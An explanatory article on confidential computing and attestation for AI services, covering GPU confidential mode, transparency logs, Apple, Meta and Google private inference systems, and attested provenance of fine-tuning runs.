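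The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the driver encrypts data with the shared keys and places it in ordinary memory, called a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it. Each message includes a tag that reveals changes, and both ends count messages so that an old one won't decrypt if someone resends it. The GPU also blocks the usual debugging connections and turns off performance counters, because these could reveal what a program is doing. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that leaves the counters on, but a verifier should reject that mode for real patient data.

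The notes and weights are unencrypted inside the GPU because, as Gu and colleagues explain, the GPU needs data in plain form in its memory to work on it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write instead that data stays encrypted in GPU memory too. The data is protected because the GPU refuses outside access and because memory inside the chip's package is hard to tap. NVIDIA says the design is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

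The clinic now must handle two reports. The processor's quote covers the virtual machine, and the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware and configuration. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an online service that checks both against reference values before the model's owner releases any decryption keys.

The processor and GPU reports can both be valid but come from different servers. A dishonest operator could supply a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere, even if both reports must contain the clinic's nonce. The software in the virtual machine links the processor to the GPU by checking the GPU, sharing keys with it, and sending the notes only to that GPU. The processor's quote includes the measurement of this software, so the clinic can detect a version that skips the check.

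The GPU's protection therefore depends heavily on the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues note that the virtual machine holds all sensitive data before sending it to the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. They cite many published flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, so a verifier that checks the GPU's firmware but accepts an outdated processor gains very little assurance.

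### Many accelerators

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results as they generate text. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, one virtual machine can use all eight GPUs in a server, but the traffic between them over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection, is unencrypted. The Blackwell generation encrypts this traffic. For both generations, the verifier needs a good report from every GPU, because a compromised GPU would receive data from the others.

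RFC 9334 calls a machine like this a composite device and describes how a lead attester collects reports from the other parts. The lead attester also reports how the parts are connected. Otherwise an operator could submit good reports for eight GPUs and connect a ninth without reporting it.

Connecting several servers is harder. Data normally travels directly between a GPU and the network card, but Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this route. The data must instead go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the second GPU. A standard called TDISP could restore the direct route by letting a processor admit a GPU or network card directly into the protected area. The required hardware and drivers were not yet available on Asad and Grunseid's system in June 2026.

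The servers must also check one another before they exchange patient data. If the measured software on the first server connects only to servers that present a valid quote, the clinic can verify that server alone and rely on its software to check the rest. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, encrypts every connection inside the rack and supports attestation of the whole rack. This would remove some of the checking within a rack, but large training runs use many racks.

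False alarms become a serious problem at that size. If one device in 10,000 fails attestation by mistake and a job needs 10,000 devices, the chance of at least one false failure is about 63%. The Trusted Computing Group says that AI supercomputers have almost no spare parts, and that a wrong result can take hardware worth millions out of service. An operator who sees frequent false alarms will be tempted to ignore real ones.

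### Which weights did it load?

The measurements described so far may not include the model. Weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so servers usually load them from a disk after the virtual machine has started. A firm could therefore run the approved serving program with a cheaper model without changing the launch measurement.

The firm can put the expected digest of the weights in the image that the processor measures at launch. The serving program hashes the weights and does not start if the result differs. The quote then identifies the model indirectly, because a different digest in the image would change the launch measurement. However, every new version of the model needs a new image and a new reference value.

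Alternatively, a single software image can load any model, hash its weights and extend a register with the digest before answering requests. The verifier sees separate measurements for the software and the weights, and can compare the weights measurement with the firm's signed manifest. The verifier must require the weights measurement, because any model will pass if it checks only the software.

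Both methods are vulnerable if the program hashes the weights on the operator's disk and then reads them again to load them, because the operator can swap the files in between. The program should first copy the weights into protected memory and hash that copy. The measured image can also include the root of a Merkle tree built from the disk's blocks. The program then checks each block against that root as it reads the disk, so a swapped block fails the check immediately.

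The settings need the same treatment because an extra adapter file, a different command-line option or a hidden instruction added to every request can change the answers without changing the main weights. In Confidential AI's system for protecting models that customers run on their own servers, the model's owner encrypts the weights, and a separate service releases the key only to the approved program with the approved options. This mainly protects the owner from theft. The clinic learns nothing about the model from it unless the clinic can see and verify the owner's policy.

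Any such comparison requires correct reference values. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) assume in *Atlas* that a trusted service maintains these values for model artifacts. In the clinic's case, the firm supplies them itself and could give each customer a different set unless it has to publish them in a log.

### After the measurement

Suppose the server starts in March with approved software. In April, an attacker exploits a bug in the serving program and takes control of it in memory without changing any files. In May, the clinic sends a fresh nonce and receives a fresh signature on the measurements from March, and all the checks succeed. The nonce shows that the chip signed the quote recently, but the measurements inside can be months old. Birkholz and colleagues warn that even when the measurements are new, a machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence.

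Operators can narrow this gap by restarting servers often from a fixed image, leaving out remote login, and measuring any code they load later. RFC 9334 also mentions a hardware watchdog, a protected timer that restarts the machine unless it keeps receiving recent proof of good health. A restart removes an attacker's code if it exists only in memory, but the attacker can break in again until someone fixes the bug they used.

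NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests. A customer who connects weeks later should still ask for a new quote, if only so the verifier can apply the latest list of known flaws.

Approved software can also do harm that its programmers intended. If the serving program's code sends a copy of each note to the firm's marketing department, its digest will still match the reference value. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to a real review, such as an audit. Since nobody can audit everything, the group suggests that vendors undergo one audit that all their customers can use, or publish their programs so that anyone can inspect them.

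### What protection costs

Confidential mode leaves the GPU's arithmetic at almost full speed. The slowdown comes when the processor sends the GPU commands and when GPUs exchange data. Asad and Grunseid found that one command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. With the popular serving program vLLM, a Qwen3.5-9B model answering eight requests at once needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation. The extra time per command adds up to roughly 2.3 milliseconds per step, which matches the measured increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds.

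Software can avoid most of this by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it as a single command. In an artificial test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Confidential mode caused a different problem for the serving program SGLang, which had to wait for each piece of generated text to be copied back from the GPU. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker so the GPU could continue.

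The table shows how much throughput, the amount of text a system generates per second, fell in confidential mode. All the tests used Intel's TDX. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Model and hardware | Workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, B300 GPUs | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out; 4–256 requests at once | 2.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Qwen3.5-397B, B300 GPUs | 8,192 in, 1,024 out; 4–256 at once | 1.0–3.6% | NVIDIA |
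| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 1,024 in, 2,048 out; 32 at once | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 1,024 in, 256 out; 32 at once | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3-8B, one B200, standard SGLang | 16–64 at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one B200, modified SGLang | Ten input and output lengths; 32 at once | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |

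NVIDIA promises 98% of normal performance in its headline, but only two of the 14 throughput results in its table reach that level. NVIDIA sells the hardware, and Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing. Still, their paper reports the bad results along with the good ones, and its explanation of where the time is spent fits the numbers.

Results on the older H100 are less favorable. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a single GPU rented from Google Cloud. Compared with normal operation, confidential mode lowered throughput by 15.0% for Mistral-7B at ten requests per second and by 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B at five. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them relative to the slower, confidential figure. The average wait for the first token also rose by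 22% and 28%, a delay that NVIDIA's table omits. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found throughput losses of only 4–8% on H100s, and the losses shrank with larger batches and inputs.

Wang and colleagues didn't examine which component caused the slowdown, so the reason for this difference is unclear. Serving software is a plausible explanation, given how much it mattered on the B200. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15–25% extra capacity at first and then testing with real traffic, which seems sensible for anyone who hasn't tuned their software. Spoczynski and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar overhead, below 10%, for Llama 2 in Intel's TEEs.

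The clinic's workload is unfavourable because its notes are long and its summaries are short. GPUs exchange the most data while processing the input, and a short answer leaves little time over which to spread the overhead of those exchanges. In a test with some optimisations turned off, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 9.0–14.5% on four B200s with inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and 256-token answers. Dividing the work differently can reduce the loss. Under similar settings, Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight GPUs without splitting its attention calculations between them, and its loss fell from 11.1% with the shortest inputs to 1.9% with the longest.

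Protection slows training more because the GPUs constantly exchange data. On eight B200s, protection made each training step 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only part of its network for each token. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training slowdown as 10–13%, but it was 24% for the 41-billion-parameter model when that model used 8-bit numbers to save time. They did not measure how long attestation and startup take, or test training on more than one server.

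## Checking a running AI service against a public log

An attestation gives the clinic a digest of the software on the rented server, but the clinic still has to decide whether to accept that digest. If the fine-tuning firm supplies the reference value to compare it with, the clinic has to trust that the firm's value is correct.

In principle, the clinic could check the service without trusting the firm by downloading the source code of the serving software and all its dependencies, reviewing it, compiling it, and comparing the resulting digest with the one in the quote. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, argue that this is impossible in practice. Reviewers overlook serious flaws for years. Cloud services also change often, sometimes every week, and a release that fixes a security hole can't wait until every customer has reviewed it.

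One proposal is to record every release in a public log before customers rely on it. The clinic then only has to check that the firm has logged this exact release, not judge the software itself. The record is permanent, and an auditor can examine it at any time.

### From the log entry to the encrypted request

The firm and the data centre prepare each release as follows:

1. The firm builds a software image and works out the measurement m that a server will report after loading it.
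2. The firm signs a statement that m is release 14 of its summarising service and registers the statement. The log returns a receipt.
3. The data centre gets the image, the statement and the receipt, and starts a confidential virtual machine from the image.
4. The software inside the virtual machine creates a key pair and keeps the private key there.

The clinic's program connects and sends a nonce. It gets back the public key pk, a quote, the chip's certificates, the statement and the receipt. It then makes these checks:

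```
1. the chip's certificates lead to the maker's root; none is revoked
2. the quote's signature verifies; the firmware is recent enough
3. report data in the quote  =  SHA-512(nonce ‖ pk)
4. measurement in the quote  =  measurement in the statement
5. the statement's signature verifies with the firm's key
6. root computed from statement and receipt  =  root signed by the log
7. the statement is still current
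```

If every check succeeds, the program encrypts the notes so that only the holder of pk's private key can read them. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Each check blocks a different fraud:

| If the clinic doesn't check | A dishonest operator can |
|---|---|
| The quote | Show a logged release and run other software |
| The key in the quote | Forward a genuine server's quote and read the notes on another machine |
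| The firm's signature | Run software that somebody else logged for another purpose |
| The receipt | Run a special build that the firm signed for this clinic alone |
| Whether the statement is current | Run an old release with a known flaw |

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest two defences against the last of these. The firm can give its statements an expiry date and renew them regularly. Alternatively, the log can issue a new receipt each day, showing that no later release had replaced this one at that time. If the clinic insists on a receipt less than a day old, the operator can keep an outdated release in use for at most a day after its replacement enters the log.

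### Special builds for one customer

Suppose an authority orders the firm to copy this clinic's notes and tell nobody. The firm writes a version of the software that forwards each note, signs it as a security update, and directs the clinic's requests to a server that runs it. The summaries look the same and the attestation is genuine, so without a log the clinic would have no way to notice.

If the firm doesn't register the new build in the log, the clinic's program finds no valid receipt and sends no notes. If the firm does register the build, the signed entry stays public, and an auditor who later examines it can show who was responsible. The firm could avoid both outcomes only with a forged quote or with the help of a log that presents a split view.

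But the entry may attract no attention. A service with weekly releases adds about 50 entries a year, and the malicious build can be listed among them under an ordinary version number. The firm can also keep all its other customers on the legitimate release. To make such targeting harder, some AI services hide from the operator which user sent each request, so it can't direct a chosen user to the malicious server. Apple calls this goal "non-targetability". A relay run by another company removes the user's network address, and an anonymous credential shows that the user is entitled to the service without revealing a name. An attacker would then have to run the malicious build on a large part of the system to have a good chance of reaching a particular user, which makes discovery more likely.

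The clinic gets less from this because it is a business customer with a named account. The firm knows which requests come from the clinic unless it accepts anonymous credentials.

### Somebody has to inspect the build

A receipt shows that a digest is public, but the Trusted Computing Group concedes that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the software. How much an inspector can find depends on what the company publishes along with the digest.

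If the company publishes the binary (the compiled program that the server loads), a researcher can compute its measurement, find it in the log, and know that users' data goes to this program. But working out what machine code does is slow. Source code is much easier to read, but a company can publish clean source code and run a program compiled from different code.

A reproducible build closes that gap, because a researcher who compiles the published source gets the logged measurement, so what they learned from the source applies to the running program. Only one person has to do this for each release, and everybody who sees the same log benefits. Rebuilding serving software is far easier than repeating a training run, but any difference in the compiler or a library can change the result. Outsiders also may not be able to get the company's exact tools.

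Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe an alternative for when outsiders can't repeat the build. The company compiles the program inside a TEE, which signs a record of the source code and the resulting binary. This requires trusting the TEE and the build tools instead. They also suggest that a log refuse a release unless the company has deposited the build files with a party it doesn't control, so that it can't destroy them when an investigation starts.

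The argument rests on deterrence. A company that expects to be caught eventually has good reason not to cheat, and customers don't have to wait for an audit before each update. This seems right for a large company with a reputation to lose. The argument is weaker for a company that a government can compel to cheat, or for an intruder who will be gone before the audit. Catching the cheating later also doesn't undo a leak of the patient notes.

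Bugs are a more likely problem than deliberate back doors. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect most compromises of TEEs to come from flaws in the software inside them, such as a memory error that an attacker exploits. The log can't prevent such attacks, but an investigator can use it to identify the faulty release, who signed it and which earlier releases share the flaw.

### Apple and Meta in comparison

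Two large consumer services already check a log before they send a user's data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system that handles requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the servers that summarise unread messages and suggest replies. Meta says these servers do not let the company read the messages.

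| | Apple | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips; since 2026 also Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs at Google | AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs |
| In the log | Measurements of all code | Digests of code, models, prompts, permitted machines and revocation lists |
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Cloudflare |
| Structure of the log | Append-only, with consistency checks | A list of signed entries, without a Merkle tree |
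| Who can get the binaries | Anyone | Researchers whom Meta considers eligible |
| Production weights | Protected against changes | Digest in the log, contents secret |

In both systems, the company that runs the servers also writes the program that checks them. Apple could ship an iPhone update that skips the checks, and Meta could do the same with WhatsApp. The log of server software wouldn't record either change. The clinic can avoid this problem by using a checking program from someone other than the fine-tuning firm.

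### Private Cloud Compute

When an iPhone needs Private Cloud Compute, it asks for a list of available servers, which Apple calls nodes. It encrypts the user's request only to nodes whose attested measurements match a release in the log. The load balancer that chooses the nodes for the list gets no information about who is asking. Because only a small subset of the nodes can decrypt any one request, an attacker who controls a single node can read only a small share of the traffic.

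Apple promises to publish the binary of every production release within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if a relevant software update is available. If Apple released weekly, a dozen newer versions could appear before researchers see the first. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduces tools that list the releases, check the log's consistency, and start a release on an ordinary Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can also modify the software and watch how it behaves.

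Apple keeps the log itself and named no outside witness when it announced the system. A researcher's consistency check therefore can't rule out a split view.

The researchers' tools run demonstration models, so outsiders can study how the software handles data but not how the production model behaves. Apple applies the same integrity protection to code and models, which should stop an intruder from changing the weights on a node. However, this protection gives the user no evidence of which model answered.

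Apple publishes only part of the source code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) mentions the components for attestation, verification and logging, and contrasts such partial releases with Intel's TDX module, which is open source and has reproducible builds. The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that without a reproducible build, nobody outside Apple can confirm that a node runs the published source. This is correct, and outsiders couldn't rebuild a complete release from partial source anyway, but the objection applies to the source. Researchers can still match the published binaries to the log and disassemble them, and a back door in the code would have to be in those binaries.

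The blog post responded to a major change that Apple announced in June 2026 in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Some requests would run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX, while Apple's own chips continue to handle others. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware trust, with Google's Titan chip as the third.

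Apple added several safeguards for hardware it doesn't build. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system, so a key from another genuine Intel processor is not enough to join. Components that could leak user data if compromised need attestation from at least two independent vendors. Apple also measures and publishes the host's operating system, which TDX alone doesn't measure. The keys that decrypt requests are kept in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

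These are sensible answers to known weaknesses of TEEs, but Apple introduced them gradually during a preview over the summer of 2026, and it had not yet published the updated security guide at the time of the announcement. An independent report by EY (2026) found that Apple's controls over how its nodes are provisioned were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. That period ended before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres, and EY gave no opinion on the AI services.

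### Private Processing

WhatsApp's checks follow the joined protocol closely. The app contains AMD's root key, the minimum firmware versions it accepts, and the public key of Cloudflare, the network company that keeps the log. Before it sends any messages, the app verifies the AMD chip's report, the nonce, the server's public key and Cloudflare's signature on each component. It also checks that each signature is for the right namespace, such as the one for the language model or for the container that coordinates requests. Without this check, Meta could present a log entry for one component as if it were for another.

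Each component has an expiry date. The virtual machine's base image, which Meta updates weekly, expires after weeks, and models expire after months. To withdraw a bad release sooner, Meta puts it on a revocation list. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, but Cloudflare's signature on each one is valid for 24 hours, so a dishonest host could keep showing an old list for up to a day.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) said that users' devices would compare measurements with a third-party ledger. A footnote in the third version of the white paper describes the ledger as "a simple log maintained by a third party", not a Merkle tree. Elsewhere, the white paper claims that the app validates an inclusion proof, but the app can only verify Cloudflare's signature. This signature shows that Cloudflare approved the entry, but not that anyone else can see it.

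Cloudflare numbers its signatures consecutively, which is a partial substitute. An auditor can download the list and look for gaps. WhatsApp users can also export a report of their requests, with the attestation, the signatures and their numbers. A report is evidence of fraud if it shows, for example, signature 812 on a digest that is missing from the public list or listed there under a different number. Reports are off by default, so an attacker could probably target most users without creating a report.

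Meta's log has a weak structure, but Cloudflare keeps it independently, so Meta would need Cloudflare's help or Cloudflare's signing key to run a secret build. Apple could create a split view alone because its log, though strongly structured, has no independent keeper. Adding witnesses would improve both logs.

Meta keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions a model gets with every request) secret and logs only their digests. It reasons that they contain no executable code, so they can't copy messages anywhere. But when a question needs current information, the model writes a web search query, which leaves the protected area in plain text and passes through Meta's ordinary servers to a search company. The secret model and system prompt therefore determine which words get out. Meta allows up to five queries per user prompt, each at most 100 characters long. It doesn't link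 queries to the user's identity, and users can see the queries and turn search off.

Outside reviewers found faults in the log checks themselves. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), from a security company that Meta let examine the system, lists more than 20 findings, including these:

- Outsiders couldn't reproduce the virtual machine's image.
- The software did not enforce namespaces.
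- Log entries did not expire.
- Verification of secret components could fail without anyone noticing.
- The servers stored models as pickle files.

So a user whose app reported a successful check could have had less protection than the design was meant to provide. The newer white paper describes enforced namespaces, expiry dates and a model format that can't contain code, so Meta appears to have dealt with several of the findings. For the first finding, Meta offers researchers binaries to inspect, which is useful but doesn't give them a reproducible build.

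NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a separate review of WhatsApp's message summaries, confirms that Cloudflare logs server images and digests of prompts. Meta has also extended the system to new uses, including whole conversations with an AI, which PPC Land describes in *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

### Private AI Compute

Google launched its counterpart in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, it was first used for suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries of voice recordings. The models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), administrators have no shell access to the TPUs, and third-party relays hide users' network addresses.

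Google's *Private AI Compute technical brief* gives outsiders less to check. For the first release, Google relied on NCC Group, an external auditor that had validated the design, and planned to add further transparency and attestation mechanisms later. The review covered a transparency log, but NCC Group (2025) noted limits on how fully it had examined several components, including the log, the relay and the servers that receive requests.

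The Hacker News reports that NCC Group found three problems in how Google had implemented attestation, and that the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal users' identities under certain conditions. Google rated the timing risk low because many people use the system at once, which makes it hard to match a request to a person.

This audit describes the software as it was between April and September 2025. Users still need a way to connect that software to the release running today, such as a log that their own devices check. Google therefore gave users weaker evidence at launch than Apple or Meta did, though it may have carried out some of its roadmap since. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) wrote for Google Cloud in June that the platform built with Apple meets Apple's transparency goals, which suggests that Google could offer its own users something similar, at least on NVIDIA hardware.

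### Releasing weights only to attested machines

The owner of valuable weights has a related problem. The fine-tuning firm might want to run its model on a hospital's own servers without letting the hospital's staff copy the files. Attestation-gated key release handles this by treating the decryption key as the secret that a server must earn. Confidential AI describes the steps:

1. The firm encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted files to the hospital.
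2. It gives the key, together with a policy, to a program called a key broker, which runs in its own confidential virtual machine.
3. The hospital starts the serving program in another confidential virtual machine.
4. That machine sends the broker an attestation that identifies the program and its options.
5. If the attestation satisfies the policy, the broker sends the key.
6. The serving machine decrypts the weights into its protected memory.

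The broker has to encrypt the key to a public key in the attestation, for the same reason the clinic encrypts its notes that way.

Ordinary key services grant keys based on a program's account name or network location. In a data centre, management software assigns those names, so whoever controls that software can give a thief's program the right name. With key release, the decision depends on the program's code.

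The policy can refer to a log. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues have model owners register their requirements as signed statements and apply them before releasing a key. A policy might accept one fixed measurement, or any release that the serving software's supplier has signed and logged. The second option saves the owner from editing the policy for each new release, but anyone who stole the supplier's key could log a malicious release and obtain the weights. The log entry would not help the owner recover them. For expensive weights, the owner should either approve each measurement or also require a signed statement from an auditor.

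### Running the log inside trusted hardware

The operator of an ordinary log can break the log's rules, for instance by registering a statement that the policy should have excluded, and auditors can discover this only afterwards. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) addresses this by running the log in TEEs, so the operator can't change the log's program without changing its measurement. The log that Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose would also run in a TEE, and could automatically reject a release unless, for example, specified tools had analysed the code.

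A CCF log runs on several machines, which hold copies of the entries and must agree before an entry becomes final. The key that signs receipts exists only inside the TEEs. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts*, a draft standard, set out how the log computes each leaf of its Merkle tree:

```
leaf = SHA-256(t ‖ SHA-256(e) ‖ SHA-256(signed statement))
```

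Here t is a digest of the log's full internal record of the entry, and e is a secret value that the log reveals only once the entry is final. TEEs have limited memory, so a machine writes entries and signatures to the operator's disk before the other machines have agreed to them. A valid receipt must contain e, which prevents the operator from using these files to assemble a receipt for an entry that the group later drops.

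This design can make trust circular. The clinic accepts a receipt because an attestation shows that the log runs approved software. To check which log software is approved, the clinic needs a reference value, which it would naturally look up in a log. If it uses the same log, malicious log software could have registered its own reference value there.

The check also depends on the log's hardware. An attacker who extracts the receipt-signing key from one of the log's processors can produce valid receipts for statements that nobody else can see. A dishonest firm could use those receipts to run a special build on a server whose own chip is sound. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised TEE could sign diverging versions of the log. If the service and the log use the same type of processor, one flaw could let an attacker both forge the server's quotes and corrupt the record that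 investigators would consult.

Even when the TEEs work, a dishonest operator could drop log entries by misusing the disaster recovery procedure. After a disaster that destroys most of the machines, the operator can start a successor log from a saved copy, with a new signing identity. Starting from an old copy would drop the entries made after it was saved.

Birkholz and colleagues recommend that clients regularly audit the log's consistency, fetch fresh attestations from its machines, and check that a successor log still contains the entries they hold receipts for. The clinic is unlikely to do this itself, but witnesses could do much of it, and they can check consistency proofs without a TEE. The first reference value for the log's software should also come from outside the log, for instance from an auditor who has reproduced the build.

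## Following a model through training and evaluation

The clinic can now check that its notes go to approved software and that this software has loaded the weights in the firm's manifest. It still has only the firm's account of how those weights were made. The clinic can't repeat the fine-tuning, so the evidence has to come from the machines that do the fine-tuning, as they run it.

### A chain of records

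Suppose the firm makes version 2 in three steps. It removes names and addresses from the hospital notes, fine-tunes the open-weight model on the result, and tests the finished model. Each step works the same way:

1. The data centre starts a confidential virtual machine, and the processor measures the software for that step.
2. The software hashes every input file.
3. It does the work and hashes the output.
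4. It writes these digests into a record, together with the digests of the records that came with its inputs.
5. It signs the record with a key that exists only inside the virtual machine. A quote ties this key to the measured software.

The firm registers each record in a log. Leaving out the signatures and quotes, the chain for version 2 looks like this:

```
Record A   input:     raw notes (digest n0)
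cleaning   program:   cleaning script (c1)
           output:    training notes (n1)

Record B   inputs:    training notes (n1), open-weight model (b)
training   program:   training code and settings (c2)
           output:    version 2 weights (w)
           previous:  SHA-256(Record A), SHA-256(publisher's manifest)

Record C   inputs:    weights (w), test questions (q)
testing    program:   test program (c3)
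           output:    score
           previous:  SHA-256(Record B)
```

Sharif's proposal also links records by digest, but a provider can write anything in the records. Here the measured software fills in the digests as it handles the files. To enter a false digest, a provider has to change the software, and the change shows up in the quote.

Matching the output of one record to the input of the next is not enough to establish a file's history, because several genuine records can describe the same file. For example, a program that only copies files would produce a record with n1 as both input and output, and the firm could show that record to hide where the notes came from. Record B therefore includes the digest of Record A, which fixes the history the training run relied on.

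An auditor with the three records, the publisher's manifest and a list of the steps that should have happened can detect many substitutions:

| Substitution | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| The data centre adds notes after the cleaning | The notes in Record B don't have digest n1 |
| The data centre starts from a cheaper model | The model in Record B doesn't match the publisher's manifest |
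| The firm skips the cleaning | Record B lists n0 as its input, with no cleaning record before it |
| The data centre shortens the training to save money | The settings in Record B differ from the agreed ones |
| Somebody alters the weights after training | The weights on the server don't have digest w |
| The firm tests a better model and reports its score | The weights in Record C don't have digest w |
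| The firm rewrites Record A after a complaint | Its digest no longer matches the one in Record B |
| The training script ignores the notes and outputs weights made earlier | No mismatch |
| Somebody puts false notes into the raw data | No mismatch |

The dishonest script in the second-to-last row produces an accurate record of which notes went in, which program ran, and which weights came out. Only someone who reads the script will see that it never used the notes. The finished weights could be hidden among the input files. The script could also download them during the run, so the virtual machine has to block network connections or record what comes through them. The firm can also train a model outside the chain and never register it, and finding such runs takes different methods.

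### Atlas

Spoczynski and colleagues built Atlas, a chain of this kind, at Intel's research laboratory. They designed it for a firm that trains models on another company's computers. The firm distrusts that company, and the firm's own customers may distrust the firm.

The training provider installs a program called the attestation client, which has two parts. The first is a "sidecar", a container that runs beside the training program, tracks the files that go in and out, and writes the records. The second obtains evidence from the processor, which isolates the training in a TDX virtual machine. The prototype connects to Kubeflow, an open-source system for managing machine-learning jobs. Kubeflow notifies the sidecar of each new file or changed setting, so the training program itself needs few changes, but a verifier then has to trust Kubeflow to report events correctly.

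The records use C2PA, a format that news and software companies developed to show where photos and videos came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends it to datasets, models and their outputs. Spoczynski and colleagues found little support for automatically writing these records for models, so they wrote their own 2,300-line library.

They extended Sigstore's Rekor to serve as the log. Their version checks each record's signature and hardware measurements on arrival and rejects the record if either is wrong. The log also holds reference values for the firm's files and the provider's software. Its operator can keep a separate Merkle tree for each round of training and put the root of the previous tree into the root of the new one, so verifiers have less to search when they follow a model through many rounds.

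When a training job takes in a file, the client has it checked in three stages:

1. Did the expected parties sign the record, and does the file match its reference value?
2. Does the hardware evidence show that the step that made the file ran as expected?
3. Is the file's history in order, as far back as the verifier's policy requires?

In the example, if the data centre had added notes after the cleaning, those notes would fail the first stage before any training began. The system stores its results, so if the firm changes only the notes, the system doesn't have to check the open-weight model again. The prototype runs these checks inside the sidecar, which belongs to the training provider. An outside auditor would need to run a separate copy.

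Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two models. The first was BERT, a language model that is small by current standards, which they followed from a pretrained version through fine-tuning to deployment. The second was a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Its training data consists of queries, each with one text that answers it and one that doesn't. For the reranker, the team adapted two base models, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B, on Intel Xeon processors, and Atlas recorded how they adapted each one.

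Training overhead stayed under 8% in every test, and most of it came from writing the records. Checking time grew in proportion to model size, but running checks in parallel and reusing earlier results cut it by up to 50%. The first version of the paper calls these results preliminary and gives no table of running times. The results also don't show how much overhead Atlas would add to a large training run, because Spoczynski and colleagues leave training across several TEEs for future work.

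### What Atlas takes on trust

Atlas assumes that the log service and the verifiers are honest and that the hardware has no known flaws. The checks depend heavily on the log service's honesty because it keeps the reference values. If its operator colluded with the data centre, it could register the digest of the altered notes as the expected one, and the first check would pass. Witnesses wouldn't notice, but the firm could if it monitored the log for entries about its own files.

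Atlas also excludes from its threat model physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing or memory access. This exclusion is awkward because the training provider is one of the untrusted parties and has physical access to the machines.

In 2025, Atlas protected data moving between the processor and the GPU but lacked full attestation for GPUs and other accelerators. Intel's joint check of processor and GPU, offered by June 2026, could fill part of this gap. A large run would still need evidence from every GPU and server.

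### Fine-tuning with a TPM

A simpler system uses a TPM instead of a TEE. Aguirre and Millet presented it in July 2024 as a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and Mithril Security. The system, AICert, fine-tunes a model on a rented machine and returns a certificate. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes how it uses the TPM's registers. During startup, the lower registers receive measurements of the firmware, boot loader and operating system. AICert then adds the rest:

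```
register 15   digest of the AICert server's certificate
register 14   digests of the inputs (code, settings, data)
              ... fine-tuning runs ...
register 8    digests of the outputs (the new weights)
```

Finally, the TPM signs a quote over all the registers. The TPM can't verify that the outputs came from the inputs, because it only stores the digests that AICert sends. The claim that these notes produced these weights depends on AICert having run the fine-tuning, so the verifier also has to check the measurements of AICert.

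AICert's verification tool compares the software measurements with known values. According to Mithril Security, users have to compare the digests of the inputs, outputs and server certificate themselves. Anyone who skips this step learns only that AICert fine-tuned some model on some data. The documentation uses SHA-1, an older hash function, for some input files. Researchers can construct two different files with the same SHA-1 digest, so a dishonest firm could in principle prepare a harmless dataset and a poisoned one with matching digests, train on the poisoned one and show auditors the harmless one.

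A TPM doesn't encrypt memory, so whoever controls the physical machine could interfere with training as it runs. The demonstration works only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft vouches for the key that signs the quote. Microsoft describes the same arrangement for its confidential virtual machines, where Azure's certificate authority certifies the key. The customer therefore relies on Microsoft for both the machine and the evidence about it.

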